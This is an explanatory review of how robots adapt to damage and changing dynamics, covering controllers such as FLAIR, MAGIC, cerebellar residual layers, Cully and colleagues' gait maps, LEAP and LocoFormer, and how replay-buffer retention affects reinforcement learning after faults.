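The researchers also tested a deep reinforcement learning program that added a correction to the driver's commands. The correction started at zero, and the program earned more reward the more closely the robot's motion matched those commands. With the program running, the robot often accelerated suddenly or drove away from the target. The researchers stopped any run in which the distance to the next waypoint grew by more than a metre, and the program never completed the chicane. They did not try it on the harder courses.

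The researchers suggest that the reinforcement learner had too little data and that the data were too noisy. How each method learns probably mattered too. Each second of driving gives FLAIR a direct measurement of what a command did, which it can apply to other commands using a few coefficients. The reinforcement learner received only a score and had to train several neural networks to work out which changes would improve it. That requires trying different commands, and on a real robot each bad one moves the vehicle. The researchers allowed no training beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning that starts from a policy trained in simulation.

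### MAGIC: features learned beforehand, four numbers learned while driving

MAGIC prepares for changing ground in advance. Its model of the robot is

dv/dt = A·v + (B + θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃ + θ₄Φ₄)·u,

where v now contains both the forward speed and the turning rate, and u contains the two commands. A and B describe the robot's normal response. Each Φ is a two-by-two matrix that a neural network calculates from the robot's velocity and camera images of the ground. The four θ values are the only part of this model that MAGIC learns while driving.

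Lupu and colleagues trained the network on 20 minutes of driving on two slopes. The training program picked random stretches of 1.2 to 30 seconds, calculated the four θ values that best fitted each one, and then adjusted the network to reduce the remaining error. The network thus learned features that could be fitted to new conditions through θ alone. After training, the network stays fixed and MAGIC changes only the four θ values.

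While driving, MAGIC updates θ 20 times a second using two errors. The tracking error is the difference between the robot's velocity and the desired velocity, as in the F-15. The prediction error is the difference between the measured acceleration and the model's prediction, and it can reveal a wrong model even when feedback keeps the tracking error small. Another term gradually shrinks θ so that old data lose influence. MAGIC then computes its commands by inverting the corrected matrix, whereas the F-15 inverted a fixed B.

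On two slopes at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the average position error was 0.061 metres with the learned features and 0.130 metres when constant matrices replaced them. Most of the difference came from the looser slope, where the soil slid under the tracks.

In an indoor test, a robot drove figures of eight while software repeatedly cut its right track's speed by 70% and then restored it. The error was 0.102 metres without adaptation, 0.079 with constant matrices and 0.070 with the learned features. With constant matrices, the robot adapted only four numbers and did not use camera images, yet this gave most of the improvement. The camera records the ground, so its images cannot show that a track has weakened.

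### What the stability proof covers

MAGIC's tracking error and its errors in θ provably shrink exponentially until they are within a bound. This bound grows with the sensor noise, the part of the dynamics that the features cannot represent, and the speed at which the true θ changes. The proof assumes that all three are small and bounded, that the simplified equation for dv/dt describes the robot, and that the corrected matrix has an inverse.

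A sudden fault violates the assumption of slow change when it occurs. If the new conditions stay steady afterward, the proof applies to the recovery, but it does not guarantee that the vehicle stays a safe distance from a wall.

In LINC, MAGIC ran with constant matrices and relied on a separate planner to avoid collisions. On the chicane, the error with MAGIC was 42% lower in forward speed and 19% lower in turning rate than in the baseline runs. These errors are not directly comparable, because they were relative to the planner's commands in the MAGIC runs and to the joystick's in the baseline runs. The software also drove the chicane about 2.5 times more slowly with MAGIC on, and slower driving is easier to control. The results therefore support the planner and controller together, but don't show how much MAGIC contributed.

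### Adding a correction to a frozen policy

Walking robots often use a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which has no simple matrix to correct. Engineers can freeze such a policy and add a corrective layer to its output:

action = policy's action + correction.

*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) bases such a layer on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that fine-tunes movement. The method first records the healthy robot's gait. After a fault, the layer compares each joint with the recording at the same point in the stride and learns a correction from the difference.

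The layer acts only when performance has dropped for some time. A gain g, which starts at zero, scales the correction and changes at each step according to

g_new = g + κ·(1 if average reward is too low, otherwise 0) − λ·g.

"Too low" means more than a set margin below the best average so far. If κ is 0.01 and λ is 0.02, g rises towards 0.5 during a long drop in performance. Once the reward recovers, g halves about every 34 steps. A correction that works therefore removes its own trigger, and if the fault is still there, performance may fall again.

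The correction for a lasting fault can be made permanent. If the correction's average squared size stays high, a separate calculation builds the slowly learned part into a fixed add-on or the policy itself. The online layer's output then returns to near zero, so the layer can correct for another fault. Jayasinghe and colleagues made a separate add-on for each severity of fault. Such an add-on would be wrong after a repair, so someone would have to remove it, or the online layer would have to learn to cancel it.

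Limits on g, on the learned weights and on their inputs together cap the size of the correction. The layer also blocks any correction that opposes the policy's action when taken over all the joints. Neither rule guarantees that the robot stays upright, and Jayasinghe and colleagues provide no formal proof of stability.

All their tests were in simulation. They report that the corrective layer raised total reward after moderate faults by about 66% for a two-legged runner and 53% for a humanoid, compared with the frozen policy under the same faults. These figures do not show how close the robots came to healthy performance. With weakened motors, the runner scored 3,612 without the corrective layer and 7,239 with it. A policy trained on varied dynamics, which it estimated during operation, scored slightly higher, at 7,548. On a four-legged robot with weakened motors, however, that policy scored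 only 3,128, compared with 4,542 for the ordinary frozen policy and 5,622 with the corrective layer.

### Limiting the correction's influence

A later paper, *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026), uses a Stability Alignment Gate to control the correction more closely. The gate caps the correction overall and at each joint. The gain depends on how far performance has fallen relative to the worst point since the change. If the correction at one joint opposes the policy, the gate reduces it only at that joint.

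They tested it on a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, by changing conditions partway through each run and continuing for 4,500 more steps. Recovery time is the number of steps the robot takes to regain half of its lost reward.

| Change | Recovery time, frozen policy | Recovery time, with correction | Final reward, frozen policy | Final reward, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% more mass | 1,950 | 168 | 100% of healthy | 104% |
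| 2.1 times the friction | over 4,500 | 189 | 93% | 97% |
| Motors at 76% | over 4,500 | 3,962 | 43% | 67% |

With extra mass, the frozen policy would have recovered without the correction, which mainly sped up recovery. Weak motors caused a lasting drop in performance, and the correction slowly recovered less than half of it. A policy trained on varied dynamics finished the weak-motor test at 91% of the reward it earned with healthy motors.

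The limits on the correction mattered more than the size of the learner. In the friction test, without limits, the learner failed to recover with 1,000, 2,500 or 10,000 features. With all the limits in place, recovery took 201, 189 and 339 steps respectively. In the mass test, removing only the rule about opposing corrections raised the recovery time from 168 steps to 3,367.

The evidence from real robots is weaker. On a ViperX robot arm with a weakened actuator response, average recovery time fell by 19.5%, from 498 steps to 401. Each average comes from ten trials, with standard deviations of 244 and 186, so the difference is about equal to its standard error if the trials were independent. A wheeled robot also recovered faster, but only in a single trial.

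### Faults that a small correction cannot repair

To compensate for a weak track, the controller must divide its speed command by the track's effectiveness. At 70% effectiveness, the track needs about 1.4 times the normal command, and at 10% it needs ten times, which the motor probably cannot deliver. The driver could still go straight by slowing the healthy track to match.

If the right track stops completely (d_R = 0), the equations give v′ = left/2 and ω′ = −left/h, so the robot cannot move forward without turning. With the tracks half a metre apart, it can only drive in a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. MAGIC's matrix then has no inverse, while FLAIR uses the nearest motion the robot can still make and leaves the remaining error to the driver.

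The corrective layer on the Go1 has a similar limit. Jayasinghe and colleagues found that it helped the robot settle after changes that the frozen policy could already handle, but did not extend the range of changes the robot could withstand. When they weakened the motors beyond that range, the robot failed with or without the correction.

Sensor faults can also cause FLAIR to make the wrong corrections. If a speed sensor reads 30% low, FLAIR would compensate as if healthy tracks were weak and drive the robot too fast. Allard and colleagues say that FLAIR will fail if its sensors fail completely or give badly wrong readings. They also expect difficulty with humanoids and robot arms, which may fall or reach another unrecoverable state before FLAIR has enough data to learn from.

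A model with few adjustable numbers learns fast because it needs little data to estimate them, but it can describe fewer kinds of faults. MAGIC's four numbers all multiply the command, so they cannot represent a gust that pushes a stationary robot. FLAIR's Gaussian process can fit more patterns, but it needs examples of them. The Go1's corrective layer has roughly 60,000 weights (2,500 features for each of 12 joints, in a fast and a slow set). It is instead limited in how far it can change the robot's actions, which also excludes some useful corrections.

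The motor in the cart with crossed wires needs a command of +0.8x instead of −0.8x, so the correction must be twice as large as the original command and opposite in sign. The cerebellar layer would block this correction, and the Stability Alignment Gate would shrink it. MAGIC could represent a reversed motor, but as its estimate moved from 1 to −1 it might pass through zero, which has no inverse. Retraining the whole policy would remove these restrictions but risk all its existing skills.

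Some machines can also work around a failed actuator by moving differently. A six-legged robot that loses a leg still has five to walk on, but it may need a new gait rather than a small correction to the old one.

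## A six-legged robot that searches for a new way to walk

A six-legged robot can walk in many ways, some of which hardly use one particular leg. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues used this redundancy to get a damaged robot walking again in about a minute. The robot tried gaits from a collection made beforehand and kept one that still worked, without diagnosing the damage.

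### Building the map of gaits

The robot has 18 motors, three in each leg, and 36 parameters describe how far and when the joints swing. Each parameter can take 21 values, which gives more than 10⁴⁷ possible gaits. To make the search manageable, the researchers described each gait by the share of time that each of the six legs touches the ground. Rounding each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and the map stores one gait per cell.

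An algorithm called MAP-Elites filled the map using a simulation of the undamaged robot. It started with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed some parameters at random and simulated five seconds of walking. The new gait went into the cell that matched its leg contacts if that cell was empty or held a slower gait. After 40 million rounds, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

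A slow gait that hardly uses the left middle leg can stay in the map because it is compared only with gaits in its own cell. If that leg breaks, that gait may be the best one still available.

### Choosing which gait to try

After damage, the simulated speeds are only a first guess. A Gaussian process, the kind of model FLAIR uses for tracked robots, corrects them after every test:

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p).

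Here μ(x) is the new prediction for gait x and P(x) is its simulated speed. The lists m and p contain the measured and simulated speeds of the gaits tested so far. The list k gives the similarity of x to each tested gait. K contains the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for noise, and stops two nearly identical tests from counting double. After a single test, the formula is approximately

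μ(x) = P(x) + k·(m − p).

Similarity depends on the distance d between the six-number descriptions of two gaits:

k = (1 + r + r²/3)·e^(−r), where r = √5·d/0.4.

Identical descriptions have a similarity of 1. If one leg's contact share differs by 0.25, the similarity is 0.75, and for very different gaits it is close to 0.

The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ(x) + 0.05·σ(x). The uncertainty σ is 1 for a gait unlike any tested so far and almost 0 for a tested one. The factor of 0.05 is small because most of the exploring already happened in simulation. The search ends when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest prediction in the map, or after 20 tests.

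Suppose the map holds only three gaits, with simulated speeds of 0.32 metres per second for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C. B differs from A by 0.25 in one leg, while C is very different from both. The robot tries A first and reaches only 0.04, 0.28 below the simulated speed. The prediction for B therefore falls by 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.21, and the prediction for C does not change.

| Gait | Simulated speed | Prediction after testing A | 0.05·σ | Total |
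|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The robot skips B, tries C and measures 0.23. No prediction is now higher, so the search ends. It would also have ended if C had measured only 0.10, because B's prediction was even lower. The stopping rule only compares a gait with the rest of the map, so the robot may stop at a gait that is too slow for its mission.

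### How well the robot recovered

Cully and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times in each of six conditions. They compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three. The table gives speeds in metres per second, using the median for the gaits found.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg at half length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
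| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median search took 8 tests and 66 seconds. The slowest 5% of searches took at least 134 seconds, longer than the "less than two minutes" in the paper's summary. The standard gait is easy to beat because it makes no allowance for damage. The robot kept about 66% of the speed of its best healthy gaits with one leg missing and 53% with two missing.

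The robot learned how fast its existing gaits were on a damaged body, but it gained no new gait. It selected from what it had learned earlier rather than learning continually. Because it only selects, nothing overwrites the gaits for its undamaged body. After the makeshift repair, the robot found a fast gait again in about half a minute.

### Falls, resets and missing behaviours

The robot selects gaits only by speed, so it does not avoid ones that might tip it over. When a damaged robot flipped, its camera could register movements of several metres. The researchers replaced such readings with zero, so a flip counted the same as standing still. That is tolerable for a small laboratory robot but not for a machine working near people. Willmer (2019) reports in *Robots are being programmed to adapt in real time* that Jean-Baptiste Mouret, one of the researchers, worried that a rescue robot learning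 by trial and error could harm earthquake survivors. Someone also had to move the laboratory robot back to its starting position, which may be impossible inside a collapsed building.

The method also depends on a simulator, and it assumes that gaits that don't rely on the broken part will behave much as they did in simulation. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) argues that the map is tailored to one hexapod and may not cover every change in the environment.

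Cully and colleagues saw the effect of an incomplete map when they tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. The arm had to reach a bin and drop a ball into it. It succeeded in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, because the map did not contain the postures that would have worked.

### Recovering without a reset

In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) let the robot learn while it walked towards a target. Their map holds about 1,500 three-second movements, each ending at a different point around the robot. Gaussian processes correct the predicted endpoints after every movement. If a movement that used to take the robot forward now turns it right, the robot can use that movement to turn right.

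A planner simulates many sequences of movements from the robot's current position. Reaching the target adds 100 points and hitting an obstacle subtracts 1,000, so avoiding collisions is a soft constraint. The robot carries out the first movement of the best sequence and then plans again.

In simulation on flat ground, damaged hexapods recovered between 57.6% and 78.1% of their ability, compared with 38.3% to 67.0% when they planned without learning. Recovery is the number of movements the healthy robot needed divided by the number the damaged robot needed. A real hexapod with a missing middle leg needed 13 movements per target with learning and 28 without. With an obstacle in the arena, it needed 18 with learning and 25 without. External cameras tracked the robot's position, the planner already knew where the obstacles were, and planning a movement could take almost a minute.

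Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues say their method should eventually learn continuously. But the computing time of the Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of samples, which limits the robot to a few hundred movements. They also suggest updating the simulator with the robot's own data, perhaps once a day, and building a new map. This would add new behaviours and bring the method closer to continual learning.

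### Several maps for different situations

A map made for a healthy robot on an ordinary floor may contain little that works on ice with a jammed leg. Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019), in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, therefore built 57 maps for different combinations of leg damage and floor friction. After each movement, their algorithm, APROL, scores the map it came from by

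e^(−c·error²),

where the error is the distance between the predicted and actual movement and c is a positive constant. Maps that the robot has seldom used get a bonus. APROL then weighs each map's score against the chance that one of its movements will reach the next waypoint.

In simulation, APROL did about as well as a version that started with a map close to the true situation, even though the researchers had left out the map that matched it exactly. A real hexapod with a blocked leg reached its goal in all eight runs and recovered up to 88% of its healthy performance, measured by travel time. Because 88% is the best result, it does not show an improvement over the 57.6% to 78.1% from the earlier simulations. Kaushik and colleagues note that with too few maps, none may fit the situation, while too many can slow adaptation.

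### A soft wrist with cuts and burns

*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a soft wrist made of six plastic lattice tubes. A camera inside the wrist measures how it deforms, and software estimates the forces on the wrist from the deformation. A cut or burn acts like a sensor fault because it changes a tube's stiffness, so the same deformation corresponds to a different force.

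Their method, LEAP, needs no simulator. The researchers instead recorded about six hours of data from intact, cut and burned tubes. One neural network learned to summarise the damage in three numbers, z. Another, W, learned to predict force from z and the tube's deformation, p. The researchers then picked 30 representative values of z. After new damage, both networks stay fixed and LEAP fits only the weights a in

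force = a₁·W(p, z₁) + a₂·W(p, z₂) + … + a₃₀·W(p, z₃₀).

For a single tube, this took 30 seconds of data and 7 seconds of computing, and reduced the average error by 87%. For the whole wrist, it took 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. The error was then 49% lower on average than with weights fitted to a different state of damage.

The researchers also mounted the wrist on a robot arm, which had to slide it along a curved surface using only the estimated forces. The undamaged wrist kept contact for 85% of the path. After they burned one tube and cut another, the arm failed to finish the path without adaptation. With LEAP, it again kept contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials. The wrist's own motors did not move in this test, so the result shows only that its sensing recovered.

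LEAP needs reliable force readings to fit its weights. The researchers used a separate force sensor and suggest that a robot in the field could lift an object of known weight instead.

LEAP can do more than choose from a map, because a blend of the 30 predictions can match damage that no single prediction represents. Its learning is still limited to those blends. The robot also cannot always return to its old weights after a repair. When the researchers glued five cut tubes back together, the tubes' stiffness differed from the original by 6% to 12%, with some stiffer and some softer.

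### Adjusting from memory

A policy can also adapt without changing any weights. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one network in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels, using about 500 times the computing power needed to train a policy for one robot. The network's input includes a long record of what the robot has recently sensed and done. When a knee locks, the record changes, so the same weights produce different actions.

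With the policy controlling it, a real four-legged robot with a locked knee began walking on its other three legs after two or three seconds. When the researchers cut off the robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it found a way to walk on the stumps. In another demonstration, a robot with wheeled feet switched to walking when its wheels locked and went back to rolling when they unlocked. It didn't need to relearn rolling because the weights for both skills had stayed the same.

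The memory can also carry over from one attempt to the next. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. This helps only where falls during early attempts are acceptable.

A six-layer version of the policy can draw on at most 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds. A broken leg keeps producing new evidence, so the policy can continue to compensate for it. But if a rare condition returns after an hour, the robot has to work out its response again. Because the policy learns only within those 18 seconds, this is not continual learning.

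Skild AI, the company behind LocoFormer, has since introduced S1, a general robot model that it says also learns from context in this way (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*).

*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter memory. A separate network estimates the robot's joint limits and body weight from the last 0.4 seconds of history and passes these estimates to a fixed walking policy. In simulation, this generally worked better than a policy that turned the history directly into actions, as LocoFormer does. On a real Unitree Go2, a 15.7-kilogram four-legged robot, the success rates over ten trials were as follows.

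| Change | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% | 80% |
| One leg limited to 10% of its range | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The paper describes walking as stable with a fully locked leg and a 5-kilogram load, but half the trials with that load failed. Identifying a change quickly does not ensure that the policy can handle it.

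### The limits of preparing for faults in advance

Many recent policies are trained on a chosen list of faults. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) prepares expert policies for leg failures on the Go2, including the loss of both hind legs. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains for joints that lose power and tests the result on a 68-kilogram robot, though the physical tests used only flat ground. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that such training does not fully cover failures outside the list. A robot with an arm may recover its ability to walk but still be too unsteady to use the arm.

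Longer lists quickly become impractical because faults can occur together. LEAP distinguishes 54 kinds of damage to a tube. Avtges and colleagues calculate that covering every combination of three would take 54³, or about 157,000, sets of measurements. They argue that roughly 54 × 3 = 162 are enough, because the combined effect of separate cuts in a lattice is close to the sum of their individual effects. This simplification doesn't work for legged robots. A four-legged robot may be able to walk after losing either one of its left legs, but fall over if it loses both.

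If no prepared behaviour works, the robot has to learn a new one, at the risk of forgetting old ones.

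## A simulated walker and arm: what to keep after a fault

A controller that must learn a new behaviour after a fault can start from what it learned before. Its weights contain the old skill, and it may also have stored records of past actions and their results. Schoepp and colleagues tested whether a controller recovers better if it keeps or discards the weights and the records. In their tests, training could change every weight in the network, whereas Jayasinghe and colleagues designed their corrective layer for cases where such retraining is impractical.

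The experiments used two simulated robots. Ant-v5 is a four-legged walker that earns reward for moving forward quickly, and FetchReachDense-v3 is an arm that moves its closed gripper to a random point. A 2024 version of the study used older releases of both. Schoepp's earlier master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithmic Adaptation to Machine Hardware Faults* (2021), suggested uses in space and disaster zones, where nobody may be able to repair a machine soon.

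### Two learners and six faults

The researchers compared two reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) collects a batch of experience, uses it to make a limited change to the policy, and discards the batch. SAC (soft actor-critic) stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Because SAC can reuse each record many times, it usually needs less experience than PPO.

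| Robot | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Restricted hip | Range of motion falls from 60 degrees to 10 |
| Walker | Restricted ankle | Range of motion falls from 40 degrees to 5 |
| Walker | Severed lower leg | Lower leg loses half its length |
| Walker | Broken lower leg, still attached | Lower half swings from a loose hinge |
| Arm | Frozen shoulder sensor | Sensor always reports −1.5 radians |
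| Arm | Slipping elbow | Joint moves 0.05 radians further than commanded |

All four walker faults affect the right rear leg, one of the two that push the robot forward. Only the frozen sensor leaves the robot's mechanics unchanged.

The researchers trained each algorithm on the healthy robot, introduced a fault and continued training. When the fault occurred, they kept the algorithm's weights and experience, only its weights, only its experience, or neither. They ran each experiment 30 times with different random seeds. They tuned the algorithms' settings only on healthy robots, because searching for new settings after a fault could take too long.

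### Results for the walker

Keeping the weights helped PPO adapt to all four leg faults. The advantage was clearest early on, and with enough training the four options for what to keep performed similarly. Keeping the old experience made almost no difference, since PPO discards it after one update.

Old experience helped SAC when it still matched the robot's dynamics and hurt when it did not. In the 2024 version, SAC did best with the restricted hip when it kept both its weights and its experience, possibly because the hip still moves normally within its remaining range, so some of the old experience remains accurate. A shortened leg, by contrast, changes what happens whenever that foot should touch the ground.

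Across the leg faults in the 2024 version, SAC generally made the best early progress when it discarded both the weights and the buffer, and usually the second best when it kept both. Keeping the weights but emptying the buffer was much worse, perhaps because the network then trained on a small set of similar records from a failing gait. The decisions about the weights and the buffer therefore have to be made together.

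The buffer's size affects how long old data can mislead the learner. In the 2024 version, the walker's buffer held 500,000 records, and each new record replaced the oldest. When the researchers compared early performance 300,000 steps after the fault, 40% of a retained buffer still came from the healthy robot. The old records would all be gone after 500,000 steps, but by then they would have influenced many updates.

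With the restricted ankle, SAC took about 1.2 days of simulated time to reach a level that PPO reached in about 10.1 days. The Farama Foundation's *ant maze* documentation gives a rate of 20 actions a second for the same type of robot. At that rate, SAC took roughly 2 million actions and PPO took 17 million.

### Results for the arm

With the slipping elbow, PPO again adapted faster when it kept its weights. The joint overshoots by a constant amount, which leaves much of the old policy useful.

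With the frozen shoulder sensor, PPO did better after discarding its weights. The old network had learned to rely on a reading that was no longer informative, and a new network can learn from the other readings without first having to unlearn that reliance.

With this fault, SAC's results barely differed among the four choices. Its buffer for the arm held only 10,000 records in the 2024 version, so any old experience was gone well before the early comparison at 30,000 steps.

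The best final return (the total reward in an episode) was about −20 with the frozen sensor and −0.7 with the slipping elbow. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulated arm, defines the reward at each step as minus the distance in metres between the gripper and its target. If an episode lasts the usual 50 steps, the gripper was on average 40 centimetres from its target with the frozen sensor and 1.4 centimetres with the slipping elbow. The arm counts as having reached its target when the gripper is within 5 centimetres of it, so the frozen-sensor result is far from a recovery.

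The score may be wrong, however. The simulator calculates the gripper's position from the joint angles, including the frozen reading. If the reward uses this position, the arm is learning to bring the miscalculated position to the target, and the return does not measure how close the real gripper came. A physical robot would have the same problem if it calculated its reward from a broken sensor.

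### Why old experience can mislead

A record in the replay buffer describes what an action did when it was recorded. If the cart's motor drops to half strength, the old records overstate how far each command will move the cart.

Suppose a learner estimates the motor's effectiveness, b, by averaging old and new records. If a share ρ of them comes from before the fault, the estimate is

ρ·b_old + (1 − ρ)·b_new.

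With 40% old records and a half-strength motor, the estimate is 0.7 instead of 0.5. A controller that sets its gain to 0.8 divided by this estimate still brings the cart to its target, but more slowly than it would with the correct estimate. With crossed wires, the same mixture gives an estimate of −0.2 instead of −1. The gain becomes −4, and each step multiplies the error by −3. The cart overshoots the target by more each time, even though most of the records are from after the fault.

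SAC learns the long-term reward of actions rather than b, but mixing records can distort its estimates in a similar way. Discarding the old records removes this error but leaves less data to average out noise. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the trade-off for a single estimated quantity:

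benefit of discarding = (ρ² − ρ_w²)·M² − σ²·(1/w − 1/N).

N is the number of records in the full buffer, and w is the number of recent ones kept. ρ is the fraction of the full buffer that is outdated, and ρ_w is the same fraction for the recent records. M is how much the fault changed the quantity, and σ is the noise in one record. The first term is the error avoided by removing outdated records, and the second is the extra noise from keeping fewer records. For example, if half of 1,000 records are outdated and the newest 100 are all current, keeping only those 100 reduces the expected squared error when M is greater than about 0.19σ.

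Yang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker. Their main learner, DreamerV3, trains a model of how the robot responds and uses it to improve the policy. They compared training on all past experience, on the newest 10,000 records, and on a selection from the robot's history chosen for variety. The table shows average returns after the change.

| Change | All experience | Newest 10,000 | Varied selection |
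|---|---|---|---|
| Motors at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternating between half and full strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Using only recent data helped after large permanent faults but hurt after small faults and when the old conditions came back. It lowered the return by 154 when the motors kept 60% of their strength and raised it by 68 when they kept 50%. The varied selection did well under all three kinds of change but performed somewhat worse when nothing changed.

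Yang and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer once, when the fault occurred, while keeping the weights. In a separate set of runs at half strength, this raised the return from 220 to 425. Emptying the buffer while keeping the weights had badly hurt SAC's performance on Schoepp and colleagues' walker. The learning algorithm may explain part of the difference. When Yang and colleagues used another algorithm, TD-MPC2, training only on recent data did not clearly help after a motor failed.

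Detecting a fault was easier than choosing what to discard. In all five runs, a detector that compared commands with changes in joint speed found the permanent loss of motor strength one episode after it happened. A rule based on the estimated size of the change and the age of the outdated data selected the better option in only three of the five. The rule had access to the complete recording of each run, which a working robot would not have.

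### Preparing a model to learn quickly

Schoepp and colleagues compared their results with GrBAL, which prepares a network in advance to learn from very little data. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to predict how a robot's state will change after each action. Before choosing an action, GrBAL adjusts the model's weights θ using only the last M steps:

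θ′ = θ − α·∇L(last M steps).

L is the prediction error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the weights, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Training uses meta-learning to search for starting weights θ that give good predictions of the next K steps after this adjustment. For the simulated ant, M was 16 and K was 10. A planner then uses the adjusted model to simulate 1,000 sequences of actions and choose what to do next.

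The model returns to θ before the next adjustment, so data from before a fault stops affecting the adjustment after 16 steps, and the robot does not need to detect the fault. But the robot also gains no lasting skill, however long it walks with the damage.

Schoepp and colleagues report that PPO and SAC outperform GrBAL, but the scores are not directly comparable. GrBAL's return is about 430, while even an untrained SAC network scores about 700 on Ant-v5. The Farama Foundation explains that the reward includes a fixed bonus for every step on which the ant stays "healthy". MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, which recreates this robot, sets the bonus to 1 and the maximum episode length to 1,000 steps, so an ant can earn up to 1,000 points just for staying upright. Nagabandi and colleagues' ant received only 0.05 per step over 500 steps, or 25 points at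 most, so nearly all of its 430 points had to come from moving forward.

There is better evidence that GrBAL's final performance is limited. In Nagabandi and colleagues' own tests with a crippled leg, an algorithm without a dynamics model eventually outperformed GrBAL after training on the equivalent of about two days of experience, compared with 1.5 to 3 hours for GrBAL.

Schoepp and colleagues also object that GrBAL requires the type of fault to be known in advance so that training can include similar ones. The simulated ant did train with crippled legs before the researchers disabled a different one. But GrBAL also controlled a small six-legged robot that had trained only on carpet, styrofoam and turf, for about 30 minutes each. When the robot lost a leg, it followed its path better with GrBAL than with two models that had not been trained to adapt. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive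 Motor Control in Changing Robot Dynamics and Environments* (2021) extended the approach to motor failure and amputation on a simulated four-legged robot, but left tests on a real one for later.

### What "within minutes" means

In the 2024 version, Schoepp and colleagues describe adaptation as "occurring within minutes". They report that PPO reached high performance on the damaged walker after 3 million steps, or 30 minutes. The 30 minutes are computing time in a simulation. A robot acting 20 times a second would need about 42 hours to take that many steps.

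Computing time and robot time can favour different algorithms. SAC took 2.4 hours to compute a million steps, much longer than PPO took for 3 million, but a robot would need only 14 hours to carry out SAC's steps. SAC's performance was still 10% to 40% lower at that point. For the arm, PPO levelled off within 100,000 steps and SAC within 50,000, which would take about 67 and 33 minutes on a real arm at 25 actions a second. With the frozen sensor, levelling off did not mean that the arm had recovered.

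A company could save time by retraining in simulation and sending the new policy to the robot, but it would have to know the fault well enough to simulate it. Learning directly on the robot avoids this diagnosis but takes the full 42 hours. Cully and colleagues' hexapod needed about a minute because it only had to choose among existing gaits.

The simulated walker can also fall without being damaged. If its body gets too low or too high, the episode ends, the robot loses the reward it could still have earned, and the simulator resets it to standing. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so SAC's 1.2 days on the restricted ankle include at least 2,000 resets, and PPO's 10.1 days include at least 17,000. A real walker, like the hexapod, would need someone to reset it, and repeated falls could break more parts.

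Neither algorithm had a safety constraint, and Schoepp and colleagues did not measure how often the robots fell or made dangerous movements. The walker's reward includes a penalty for large actions, but such actions can still increase the total reward if they add enough speed. Reinforcement learning without prior training had already proved hard to control on the tracked robot in the FLAIR tests.

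Schoepp and colleagues also assume that something has detected the fault. This signal determines when the learner discards any weights or experience, and the researchers also used it to restore PPO's learning rate, which had fallen during the original training. A false alarm could erase a working skill. The experiments end with the robots still damaged, so they do not show whether the adapted policies would work after a repair.

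## Robots damaged and repaired under a speed limit

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, added repairs and a safety constraint to experiments like those of Schoepp and colleagues. They removed legs from simulated running robots, later put the legs back, and recorded a violation whenever a robot broke a speed limit. In a larger 2026 study, Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms and added a robot arm that must not knock over a coffee mug.

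### Three conditions on one policy

Coursey and colleagues define safe continual reinforcement learning as the search for a policy π that meets three conditions at once. Let R_k be the total reward a policy can expect in condition k, such as "back leg missing", and let C_k be its expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximise R_now(π),

with R_k(π) ≥ R_k(π_k) − ε for every earlier condition k,

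and C_k(π) ≤ d_k for the present condition and every earlier one.

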